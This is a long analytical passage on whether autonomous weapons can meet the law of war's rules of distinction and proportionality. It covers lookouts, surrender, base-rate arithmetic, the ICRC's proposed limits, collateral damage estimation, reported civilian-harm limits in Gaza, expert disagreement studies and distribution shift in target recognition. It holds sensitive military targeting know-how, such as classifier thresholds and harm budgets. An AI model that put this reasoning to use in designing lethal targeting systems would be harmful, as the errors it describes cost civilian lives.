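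A lookout is much harder. In another scenario, leaders of the Delta Armed Group are about to meet in a crowded neighbourhood, and lookouts along the access roads will warn them if Alpha's soldiers approach. Suppose a weapon protecting those soldiers detects a man on a street corner with a phone to his ear. The three tests, together with the protection of people who are out of the fight, give this rule:

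Lawful target = *H* ∧ *C* ∧ *N* ∧ ¬*O*

*H* stands for sufficient harm, *C* for direct causation, *N* for a link to the conflict and *O* for being out of the fight. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The logic is simple, but the weapon needs a value for each letter to apply it.

*H* is true if the man is sending a warning, because a warning could spoil Alpha's operation. The camera shows only that he is on the phone. Alpha might intercept the call, but then a person or a machine has to interpret what he says.

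*C* depends on how closely his call is connected to this raid. A warning that soldiers are two streets away is part of a specific operation. A resident who tells the group every week where Alpha's patrols go may be helping only with unspecified future attacks. Many cases fall between these two, and a person has to decide how specific the help must be.

*N* is the hardest. The man may be telling his sister to keep her children indoors because soldiers are coming. He would be making the call from the same corner at the same moment, perhaps in the same words. The test in the ICRC's guidance is the purpose of the act itself, so the weapon would need to determine whom he is calling and why, though not his private thoughts.

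A designer could replace the three letters with things a machine can measure. The rule might allow an attack on anyone who is within 300 metres of the meeting, is facing the road and makes a call within a minute of the soldiers' arrival. Software can check all of that, but the rule would permit killing someone who calls home on seeing the soldiers. Requiring that the call go to a number linked to the group would exclude most of these people, but it would still permit killing a fighter's mother who calls her son. Each condition improves the rule without making it equivalent to the law. The phone number condition, which is the most useful, also relies on an intelligence officer's earlier judgement about whose number it is.

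The ICRC's position paper has a simpler example of the same problem. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for his own profit is a thief and remains protected from attack. If he steals them to help the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities, even though the theft can look identical.

An opponent can also exploit the signs a designer chooses. In a UNIDIR scenario, insurgents planting bombs on a main road sometimes disguise the work as civilian roadworks. Alpha could give the weapon a list of authorised roadworks and have it treat other digging as suspicious. The insurgents could then avoid suspicion by digging at an authorised site, and the weapon could mistake a villager filling in a pothole for an insurgent.

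### Surrender and wounds

The law prescribes no single way of surrendering, and even a white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC notes that Belgium, Cameroon and France, among others, regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. Sensors may also record much the same movements when a soldier puts down a rifle and raises his hands as when he is about to lift a weapon to his shoulder.

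A rule for recognizing wounded soldiers is no easier to write. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, wave his arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy's lines for medical help, but a healthy soldier also lies still when aiming a rifle and crawls when attacking. A soldier's legal status can also change within seconds.

Designers can make the rule cautious, since wrongly sparing a soldier is lawful. The weapon could hold fire whenever someone lies still, drops an object or raises an arm. This would protect many people, but enemy soldiers would soon learn to lie down when they heard a drone. Lying down is not a war crime, although feigning surrender in order to attack is. A force that found its weapons useless against prone soldiers would be tempted to relax the rule.

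The ICRC argues that using a weapon that targets people but cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It thinks this is especially likely with swarms or other large-scale use. A defender of such weapons could compare them to artillery shells, which don't recognise surrender either but can lawfully be fired at an occupied trench. I find the comparison weak for a drone that selects people one by one, because it has a sensor pointed at the person it is about to kill, whereas the gunner cannot see each soldier in the trench.

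### How much doubt is too much

The hard part of programming the presumption of civilian status is deciding when a person's status is "unknown"; the instruction to hold fire in that case seems easy to write. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, and the ICRC's position paper rejects the idea that a number could replace an assessment of whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack".

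If any doubt were enough to rule out an attack, hardly any attack in wartime would be lawful. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The US manual at first stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Since a revision in 2023, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but like the British declaration, it does not express the threshold as a percentage.

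The British reading suggests that the confidence needed to attack may depend on the danger to soldiers. In a UNIDIR scenario set in a forest where some civilians live, Alpha's sensors detect a group on a trail at dusk, carrying long objects that could be rifles or tools. If an autonomous weapon is patrolling the trail alone, waiting for a better view puts no soldier at risk, so a commander has little excuse for attacking in doubt. If it is protecting nearby troops, the commander may argue for a lower threshold on the same evidence. A governor could store a separate threshold for each role. Even a closer look might not show whether the group are civilians, since civilians may carry rifles for hunting.

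### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

The arithmetic of the rocket launchers and lorries also applies to people. Suppose 1,000 people are in an area and 20 of them are lawful targets. A classifier finds 95 per cent of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else:

- Correct: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- Wrong: 0.02 × 980 = 19.6, or about 20

Slightly more than half of the people the system flags are protected. For 99 per cent of the people flagged to be lawful targets, the system could make only one wrong flag for every 99 correct ones. With 19 correct flags, that allows about 0.19 wrong flags among the 980 protected people. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, or one protected person in 5,000.

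Armed forces can reduce false alarms by requiring confirmation from more than one source, a safeguard that Persi Paoli and colleagues assume Alpha and Beta have. If two sensors each have the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same person only 0.04 per cent of the time. Both will also flag only about 18 of the 20 lawful targets. About 98 per cent of the people flagged by both would be lawful targets. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A farmer with a rifle looks armed on both camera and radar, and a third sensor would probably make the same mistake.

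Changing where the force uses the weapon can help more than improving the classifier. Suppose it sends the original classifier against a trench system where 900 of 1,000 people are lawful targets. The classifier correctly flags 855 of them and, at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, wrongly flags two of the other 100, so more than 99 per cent of the people it flags are lawful targets. However, the other 100 are likely to be wounded or surrendering soldiers and medics, most of them in the same uniform as the lawful targets. A false-alarm rate measured on civilians in a town is a poor guide to how often the classifier would wrongly flag this group. If it relies on uniforms and flags 95 of them, one in ten of the people it flags is protected.

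### Sharkey's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has long argued that machines cannot meet the requirement of distinction. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he points out that British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras just by wearing hooded jackets, so recognising moving people from the air in war would be much harder. He also argues that a computer can follow a procedure only if people specify every element of it in a programming language, and the law provides no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. The Protocol defines civilians mainly by exclusion, as people who do not belong to the armed forces or certain other categories. He adds that even a machine with good sensors would lack the common sense to understand what is happening around it.

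The campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) makes the same point with the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot". The programmer can write the command not to shoot, but has no test for whether a target is civilian.

The point about sensors is weaker now because machine vision is far better than it was in 2012. The point about definitions applies more to governors than to trained models, which can learn to recognise things that nobody has defined. But people must label the training examples, and two lawyers may label the lookout differently. Machines also now have some common sense. The best language models that Li and colleagues tested respected most of the legal constraints, but they received their facts in writing, whereas a weapon has to work them out from what its sensors detect.

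Some critics of Sharkey's conclusion say that it sets too high a standard. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), includes the argument that distinction cannot require perfection from machines when people are incapable of it, and that a responsible commander may take some risk of a mistake. It does so even though Sharkey helped to found ICRAC and the group opposes autonomous weapons. If the argument is accepted, the dispute is about what machines can do and how much risk is acceptable. The argument is strongest on the first of the two readings that Boulanin and colleagues describe, in which only results matter in law.

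Another reply is that a weapon's reliability depends on where it is used and who uses it. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory but often jams in a sandy desert, unless a trained marine keeps the sand out. Similarly, an anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source it detects and usually cannot tell military transmitters from civilian ones. If a commander fires it where both are present and it hits a civilian transmitter, the commander has used a predictable weapon negligently. The right comparison is therefore between people using autonomous weapons and people using other weapons for the same task. UNIDIR's compendium includes nearly the same question for every scenario: would the autonomous weapon comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect?

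There is little public evidence for comparing human and machine error rates in distinguishing lawful targets. The analysis of civilian casualties that Devitt and colleagues describe does not give a human error rate, because it omits cases where soldiers correctly held fire. Tests of language models give machine error rates, but only for written scenarios without real sensors. A fair comparison would test humans and machines in the same situations, including ones with lookouts and wounded soldiers, and count both wrongful attacks and missed targets.

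If Sharkey's claim is that no machine can comply with distinction anywhere, it is too strong. A weapon that attacks warships on the open sea does not need a definition of a civilian. His argument remains persuasive for weapons that target individuals in places where civilians live, because the missing definition matters most and the base rates are worst there.

### The Red Cross's proposed limits

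The ICRC responds by proposing to take the hardest judgements away from the weapon. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes two additions to the group's text. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, as earlier drafts of the text did.

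The main reason for both is the delay between activation and attack. In the ICRC's view, people must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when they activate the weapon, so the weapon should attack only targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. A tank usually meets this condition, but a bus may not, and a soldier can surrender at any moment. This argument is less convincing if a machine may lawfully check the target again just before the strike, but the machine would then need all the predicates that are hard to supply.

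The ICRC also has reasons that do not depend on how well the software works in battle. Police and security forces might adopt weapons built to target people, although human rights law generally allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. States, armed groups and criminals could also acquire such weapons or modify them for unlawful attacks. A perfect classifier would not remove these dangers, because its owner could set it to identify different people.

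The two limits would greatly reduce what engineers have to formalise. They would no longer need rules for direct participation or the purpose of a bridge. In the UNIDIR convoy, an autonomous weapon could attack the armoured vehicles but not the commercial truck, even if it was full of munitions. It could not attack the sniper, the lookouts, the men digging in the road or the group in the forest. Alpha's soldiers could still attack any of them lawfully with other weapons if they had enough information. The limits would hinder Alpha most where it has few soldiers or unreliable communications, which is also where it would most want autonomous weapons.

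Deciding what counts as military "by nature" would still take judgement in borderline cases. A tank clearly qualifies, but an army lorry of a model that farmers also buy may not, nor may a pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back. States could settle many such cases by agreeing on a list of vehicle types, which a governor can apply as a rule. The weapon would still have to recognise the listed vehicles correctly, and some of them would have civilians nearby.

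## Whether proportionality can be computed

An autonomous weapon that attacks only rocket launchers can still break the law. If a crew parks its launcher beside a block of flats, the launcher remains a military objective, but the expected harm to civilians may be too great for an attack to be lawful. Gillard (2018) calls the essence of the proportionality rule uncontroversial and notes that the rule matters more as fighting in densely populated areas becomes more common. To apply it, a machine must forecast the harm to civilians, assign a value to the military advantage and compare the two.

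### Forecasting the harm

Expected civilian deaths are the easiest part to calculate. For each building within reach of the blast, staff can multiply the number of people likely to be inside by the chance that the weapon kills each of them, then add up the results. Suppose the launcher stands between the flats and a shop:

| Time of attack | Flats | Shop | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 40 people × 5% = 2 | 1 person × 50% = 0.5 | 2.5 |
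| Afternoon | 10 people × 5% = 0.5 | 12 people × 50% = 6 | 6.5 |

Attacking at night would save four lives on average. But if displaced families have moved in and 120 people now sleep in the flats, the average death toll at night also rises to 6.5, and a camera above the roof would not show that they were there.

American staff use a more detailed procedure called collateral damage estimation, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2012 manual, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. They first check whether any civilian building lies within the weapon's reach. If one does, they check again with better data on the weapon, its fuse and its angle of approach. If civilians are still at risk, they estimate casualties from tables of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night. The manual warns that the estimate leaves out passers-by and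 secondary explosions, such as ammunition catching fire.

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, note that such tools have forecast harm quite accurately when staff had time to plan. An autonomous weapon could carry the same tables. Its camera would also show the street seconds before impact, so it might spot the passers-by whom the tables miss, but it would be much worse placed to learn about the families in the flats.

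The law counts injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths, and an attack may do further damage at a distance, for example by cutting the power to a hospital. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (2025) offers a way to record how civilian infrastructure, military systems and their components depend on one another, which could help staff trace such effects. Putting all this harm on one scale already requires a value judgement. Zurek and colleagues point out that every commander agrees five civilian deaths are better than ten, but that it is much less clear how the loss of a museum full of art compares with the loss of a hotel with civilians inside.

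### What the advantage depends on

The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) observes that academic writing often examines civilian harm but does not thoroughly analyze military advantage.

The value of destroying an enemy launcher depends on the attacker's plans. If a brigade is going to cross a river within the launcher's range at dawn, destroying it may save dozens of soldiers. If the general cancels the crossing, destroying it matters much less. A munition's camera would show the same vehicle in both cases, so somebody has to enter the target's value, and that value is valid only while the plan holds. The weapon's sensors can correct it in a few cases, such as when they show that the launcher has already burnt out and destroying it would bring no advantage.

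Zurek and colleagues try to make the value less arbitrary by splitting it into parts, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activities, and combining them into a score with a formula. This lets a reviewer see why a target scored highly, but somebody still has to decide how much disruption is worth a kilometre of ground.

### The reasonable commander

Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other, even with good figures for both. Courts deal with this by asking whether the attacker's judgement was reasonable.

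The leading case on proportionality is *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a Bosnian Serb general for his part in the siege of Sarajevo. According to the ICTY's summary, the test is whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. The lawfulness of an attack therefore depends on what the attacker could have foreseen, even if the actual casualties turn out to be much higher or lower.

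One incident in the case was the shelling of a football tournament in the suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. Although there were soldiers in the crowd, the trial chamber held that an attack on about 200 people, including many children, would clearly be excessive. It didn't need a numerical ratio for weighing soldiers against children to reach that conclusion.

The phrase "reasonable military commander" appears in a report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia that a committee wrote for the tribunal's prosecutor in 2000. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably put different values on military advantage and civilian harm, and that commanders with different backgrounds might also disagree in close cases. It expected them to agree in many cases where the harm was clearly disproportionate. *‘Excessive’ ambiguity* (2013) examines American practice and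 argues that states need further procedures to clarify what counts as excessive.

The law therefore leaves a range of acceptable answers between the clearly lawful and the clearly excessive, but a program needs a specific threshold. A designer could set it at the cautious end of the range, though nobody has established where that end is.

Applying the standard also requires deciding whose information counts. If staff at headquarters know about the families in the flats but that information has not been passed to the munition, a commander could hardly defend the attack by pointing to what the munition's camera showed. The facts "available" to the person who launched the weapon include whatever that person could reasonably have passed on to it.

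### Numbers that decide who must approve

Armed forces have long attached numbers to expected civilian deaths. The American term for the threshold is "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If the estimate for a strike is above this value, the officer planning it must ask someone more senior for approval.

In July 2003, Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that during the invasion of Iraq, any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians had needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. The value of 30 determined who made the judgement. Commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above that value, and Rumsfeld approved all of them.

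A cut-off value therefore can't replace the legal test. With a cut-off of 30, a strike expected to kill 20 people to destroy one lorry would fall below it but probably be unlawful, while a strike above it may be lawful if the target matters enough. If engineers copied the value into a governor as the most harm it may permit, they would turn a rule about who decides into a standing permission for strikes below it. Testing can create a similar problem. Drinkall drew on military practice to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm when testing language models. A model that stays within such thresholds matches military practice but may not comply with the law.

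### Reported limits in Gaza

The best-known recent figures come from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used to mark suspected militants during Israel's war in Gaza. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender had marked. Abraham's sources also said the army had several times authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians for a battalion or brigade commander.

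The army denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its officers assess the expected advantage and harm for each target individually and do not strike when the harm would be excessive.

The New York Times published a longer investigation in December 2024, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike on a wide range of targets. In earlier conflicts, officers could sometimes risk five civilians and only rarely ten or more. A second order the next day limited the number of civilians endangered to 500 per day, and the army dropped that limit two days later. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that its forces had consistently followed the law.

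The reported figures and the army's reply are partly compatible, since officers can assess each strike individually and also work under a maximum. The dispute is about whether they really assessed the strikes that fell below it. For someone designing a governor, the accounts suggest that such a limit may be raised under pressure, and software would have enforced a limit of 20 as reliably as a limit of five.

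### Testing Arkin's table

Arkin's table of military necessity and permitted damage would not test proportionality even if the designers replaced their invented values with better ones.

For targets at the highest level of necessity, the table permits "high" damage, its top category. It therefore sets no upper limit on damage for these targets, and it permits a strike that would kill 5,000 civilians as well as one that would kill 50.

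The table also leaves out the chance of success. The prototype's guided bomb is 4.5 times as likely as its missile to destroy a small convoy, but the permitted damage is the same for both. A commander who would accept a given amount of harm when success is nearly certain has no obvious reason to accept the same amount when success is much less likely.

Another problem is that the "carnage" figure the governor is designed to minimise includes enemy soldiers, whose deaths the law does not count as incidental harm. If every casualty has the same weight, the governor will choose a release point that kills two civilians and three soldiers over one that kills one civilian and ten soldiers.

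The table works much better for the least important targets. It permits no collateral damage in attacks on them, and an attack cannot be disproportionate if nobody has reason to expect it to harm civilians.

### The least harmful strike may still be excessive

Arkin and colleagues named the algorithm that searches for a weapon and release point "Calculate_Proportionality". It mostly carries out a precaution that Article 57 requires, and searching the release points is a good way to do that. Suppose, though, that attacking a single supply lorry would kill 12 people from the best release point and 30 from the worst. Choosing the best one over the worst would save 18 lives, but it would not show that destroying the lorry justifies killing 12 people.

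Zurek and colleagues keep these questions apart. Their proposed system puts every possible attack through five tests:

1. If several targets offer comparable advantage, the attack is on the one with the least expected civilian harm.
2. The expected harm is not excessive for the advantage. A number called the proportionality coefficient sets the boundary.
3. No other option has a better ratio of advantage to harm.
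4. The attack meets the commander's minimum requirements, for instance for military advantage.
5. It breaks no treaty on weapons.

The system then ranks whatever passes by military advantage. This is clearer than Arkin's design, and a lawyer could inspect each test separately. But the third test can rule out an attack on the launcher because an attack on an almost empty trench has a better ratio, since it may bring little advantage but put nobody at risk. The fourth test may then reject the trench attack as too trivial, which leaves no attack at all, although attacking the launcher might have been lawful. This error spares civilians, and engineers could fix it by applying the commander's minimum first.

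The coefficient in the second test is harder to set, because the model doesn't include a value for it. Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty is valuing harm and advantage, more than balancing them. They suggest writing formulas for these values or training a model on outcomes that people have scored.

### Ten small strikes and one large one

A limit on each strike can also allow or forbid the same total harm depending on how the targets are arranged. Suppose the rule is "no more than one expected civilian death per strike", and the enemy has ten supply lorries. If the lorries are parked far apart, each beside a house, the rule allows ten separate strikes with one expected death each. If they are all in one yard, and a single bomb would destroy them with ten expected deaths, the rule forbids the strike.

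| Plan | Lorries destroyed | Expected deaths | Limit of one death per strike | Limit of one death per lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate strikes | 10 | 10 | Every strike passes | Every strike passes |
| One large strike | 10 | 10 | Fails | Passes |

Under the limit per strike, a force can make the large attack acceptable by splitting it into smaller strikes. A limit per lorry removes the inconsistency but has no ceiling, so destroying 1,000 lorries would justify 1,000 deaths. It also assumes that every lorry is worth the same. If the enemy has ten lorries and needs four to supply its front line, the supplies stop only when the seventh is destroyed. Judged one at a time, the strikes on the other nine bring little advantage, but a limit of one death per lorry would allow a death for each of them.

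When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that military advantage should be assessed for the attack as a whole, and several other states made similar declarations. Under this reading, a commander may count the advantage from all seven strikes together, but to be consistent must also add up the harm from all seven. However, a munition that checks only its own strike cannot determine where the whole attack begins and ends.

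One solution is a shared budget. The commander gives a group of munitions a total, say three expected deaths, and each munition deducts its forecast before it attacks. If the munitions can't communicate, the commander would have to divide the budget before launch. Ten munitions would then get 0.3 expected deaths each, which may be too little for any of them to attack anything near a house. The reported limit of 500 civilians a day in Gaza was also a budget. Staff may also come to treat a budget as an allowance to use up, much as a policy trained under a limit on average harm uses the whole limit.

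### One certain death or a one-in-ten chance of ten

Suppose one attack will certainly kill one civilian, while another has a 10 per cent chance of killing ten and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, so 100 attacks of either kind would kill about 100 civilians.

A system that uses only the average treats the two attacks as equal. Zurek and colleagues use an average, but they first discard outcomes that have no "reasonable chance" of occurring, and somebody has to set that threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, both attacks count as one death. With a threshold of 15 per cent, the second attack counts as harmless, and so would a 14 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people. A system that uses only the worst case treats the second attack as ten times worse than the first.

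The attacks also differ in whether the attacker can reduce the risk. The ten people might be a family who are at home one day in ten. If the munition can circle until it detects whether they are home, it can attack nine times out of ten without hurting anyone. Waiting would not save the civilian whose death is certain. Failing to check could therefore make the second attack unlawful under Article 57, even if one expected death would not be excessive. A governor that stores only the product of probability and deaths cannot distinguish the two cases. It should store the probability, the number of people at risk and whether further observation could resolve the uncertainty.

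### When experts judge the same attack

If proportionality has no formula, engineers might train a model on the verdicts of good judges. That would work best if good judges agreed, which De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested in *Unreliable Protection* (2020).

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes research involving 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American citizens. The researchers presented two wartime scenarios and asked how much collateral harm to civilians would be legitimate. They then assessed how closely the participants in each group agreed, whether their answers changed with facts that ought to matter, and how well they resisted bias.

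Unlike ordinary citizens, the experts and officers responded to the relevant facts. They also understood the principle well in the abstract. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing on a number. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, but "they couldn't".

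The participants judged short written scenarios, whereas real commanders have intelligence staff and lawyers. Better information might bring commanders' forecasts of harm closer together, but it is less likely to make them agree on how many deaths a given advantage justifies, which is the question the participants answered. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the results, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

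Other research finds a similar mixture. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the targeted killing of suspected terrorists, and their judgments did respond to relevant facts. Politics also affects such judgments, at least among the public. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which conservatives accepted more unintended civilian deaths than liberals, whether the war involved a real adversary, a partner or an invented country.

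### What a model would learn from their verdicts

Suppose five officers are asked for the most civilian deaths they would accept in destroying the launcher, and they answer 0, 2, 5, 10 and 50. A model trained on these answers to predict the average would permit 13 deaths, which four of the five officers would reject. A model trained to predict the median would permit five, and one trained to satisfy every officer would permit none. Each would have learned correctly from the same data, and choosing among them is an ethical decision, though it would look like a technical setting.

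The choice of officers also matters. A model trained on the judgments of the Israeli officers in the experiment would probably permit less harm than one trained on those of the Americans. More data would not remove the difference, because it would only give a more precise measure of the disagreement without showing which group is right.

The experiment suggests that a model could learn to rank attacks from experts' verdicts, because experts respond to the right facts. It could learn, for example, to accept less harm as a target becomes less important. The verdicts do not establish how much harm is too much for any given target, so somebody with authority would have to set that level and answer for it.

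Human commanders disagree just as much, so one could fairly argue that a trained model is no worse in any single attack. It would also treat similar cases alike. Over a whole war, though, the errors of many commanders may partly cancel out, while a model that permits too much harm will do so in every attack.

### Formal models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept trying to formalise the proportionality test. Several of the recent models come from Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands.

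In *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Scharringa combined a neural network with fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "civilian deaths are high" can be partly true. Under one rule, an attack is highly disproportional if injuries are low, deaths are high, civilian property is damaged and the military advantage is very low. They built four versions in 2025, with either two or four possible verdicts, and with or without psychological harm as a factor. The versions gave the right label between 61 and 72 per cent of the time. Maathuis and Scharringa acknowledge that "excessive" is subjective and depends on context.

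*Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) presents a reinforcement learning program that scored 100 per cent because it only had to learn an expert rule's answers for 54 possible attacks. Maathuis described each attack with four labels: injuries, deaths and military advantage (each low, medium or high), and damage to civilian objects (yes or no). The rule had already classified every combination as proportional or disproportional. The program gained 10 points for matching the rule and lost 10 for contradicting it. After about 100 rounds of training, it matched the rule in all 54 cases, 34 proportional and 20 disproportional.

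The program had learned a table that somebody gave it, so looking up the answers would have worked equally well. Its perfect score doesn't show that the table is right. When Maathuis changed the rule to include psychological harm, the number of disproportional cases rose to 22, and the program learned that table perfectly too. The difficult steps come earlier, when someone decides that eight deaths are "medium" or that a launcher offers "high" advantage.

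Related models use other methods for much the same task. *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations based on SARSA and PPO Models* encodes expert rules with two other kinds of reinforcement learning. Maathuis's *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* evolves yes-or-no rules, and her *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation* starts from rule tables and adds changes across space and time. These models may help researchers compare ways of storing a judgement that somebody still has to supply.

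*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) comes closer to modelling a changing operation. It simulates a human and an AI system spending an hour planning how to suppress an air-defence network without firing at it, at the risk of cutting off civilians' fibre connections. The team at first finds a lawful balance, but loses it when uncertainty is high, because the military advantage becomes negative while the expected harm stays high. This is partly because the model makes military advantage depend on how much authority the team has. The result is still a good reason to repeat the assessment until the last moment, since the correct verdict may change within the hour.

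### How much a commander can delegate

The most optimistic view is that proportionality is computable in principle. Anyone who approves some attacks and rejects others is already trading civilian lives against military advantage at some rate, even if they never state it. A machine could apply a stated rate more consistently, and since the law requires only a reasonable judgement, it would not need to find a single correct answer. This argument is persuasive for extreme cases, because a program could reliably reject an attack that would kill hundreds of people to destroy one lorry. In less extreme cases, the experiment by De Wijze and colleagues suggests that there is no shared rate to program, so the machine would apply the rate of whoever configured it.

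Others think that trying to compute proportionality misunderstands what it requires. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the use of numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI, and argues that relying on models can displace the qualitative judgement the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. It also stresses that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the weighing. Under limits like those reported in Gaza, an officer under pressure may check only whether an attack falls below the number. But people judging without numbers did not agree either, and a lawyer can challenge a written limit more easily than a commander's unexplained impression.

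That reply doesn't answer the separate legal objection that a person must make the value judgement, however good the machine is. According to Boulanin and colleagues, states still have to settle whether the law requires, permits or forbids handing such judgements to machines, in part or in full.

A middle position is that a machine may compute proportionality within limits that a commander sets beforehand. The commander knows the plan and so decides how much harm each kind of target could justify, and where and until when each limit applies. The weapon forecasts the harm just before it attacks and holds fire if the forecast is over the limit. The design by Zurek and colleagues allows this kind of division, since a commander can delegate some tests and keep the others, and remains responsible for the attack in either case.

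This position is the most convincing of the three, because it gives the machine the part it can estimate and leaves the valuation to someone who can be held to account. Its weakness is that the valuation can go out of date. If the general cancels the river crossing after launch, the launcher loses most of its value, but a munition without a communications link will still apply the old limit. Giving the limit a short expiry time reduces this problem but does not remove it.

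The safest limit on expected civilian harm is zero. If the weapon may attack only when there is no reason to expect any, nobody has to compare lives with military advantage. The remaining task is to detect civilians, which is difficult but at least a question of fact. Any higher limit requires the commander to decide in advance how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in a place the weapon has not yet found.

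## How both kinds of restraint fail when conditions change

A commander who sets limits before launch and an engineer who trains a policy in a simulator both have to guess what the weapon will encounter. If they guess wrong, the weapon faces distribution shift. The scene can look different, the mix of objects can change, or familiar objects can take on a new meaning, and each of these changes weakens a different part of the weapon's restraint.

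### Looks, numbers and meanings

Snow, smoke or a new sensor changes how a scene looks. A rocket launcher under snow is still a lawful target, but its image no longer resembles the ones the classifier was trained on, so the classifier makes more mistakes. A governor's written rules stay as the lawyers approved them, but these mistakes give wrong values to the predicates the rules depend on. A trained policy that uses the classifier's labels inherits the same errors. If the policy uses the raw image instead, its restraint may fail together with its recognition, because the same parameters produce both.

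The mix of military and civilian vehicles on a road changes when, for example, refugees join the traffic. Suppose engineers tested a classifier on equal numbers of each, and 19 out of 20 vehicles with a score of 0.95 were military. Then people flee a nearby town, and there are ten civilian vehicles for every military one. The classifier tells the two apart as well as before, but the odds that a vehicle with that score is military fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, or about 66 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, staff would have to raise the threshold to about 0.995. They can do this in a governor by changing one setting, provided somebody tells them about the refugees, but a trained policy would need more training.

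A familiar object can mean something different when people put it to a new use. Fighters may carry ammunition in pickups one month, and families may flee in the same pickups the next. An ambulance that starts carrying ammunition can lose its protection, though under Additional Protocol I only after its users ignore a warning. The labels "pickup" and "ambulance" are still correct, but the rule for how to treat the vehicle is out of date. In a trained policy, the outdated part is the lawful and unlawful labels that people gave the training examples.

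| Change | Example | What fails in a governor | What fails in a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene looks different | Snow, smoke, a new sensor | The predicates | Recognition, and sometimes restraint with it |
| The mix changes | Refugees join the road | The confidence threshold | The threshold it absorbed in training |
| The meaning changes | Pickups now carry families | The rules | The labels on the training examples |

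Neither a rewritten rule nor a retrained policy reaches a munition that is already in the air without a communications link.

### Recent tests in new scenes and weather

Radar can image the ground at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for recognising targets. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every image of a standard benchmark with ten types of military vehicle. A network given only the surrounding strip of ground still identified the right type 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The training and test images shared the same ground, so the network could use it to tell the vehicle types apart.

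On a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network scored 96.8 per cent in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8 per cent in new ones. A network given only the vehicle, without the background, scored 30.8 per cent in the new scenes, so the background had been misleading the first network. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and scored 16.8 per cent.

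Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those in training. It averaged 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Shaya then gave the network images from the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. It recognised the missing types only 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images from that angle, and it classified most of them as types it had seen from that angle. An army that collects new pictures of enemy vehicles but none of ambulances could therefore make its classifier worse at recognising ambulances.

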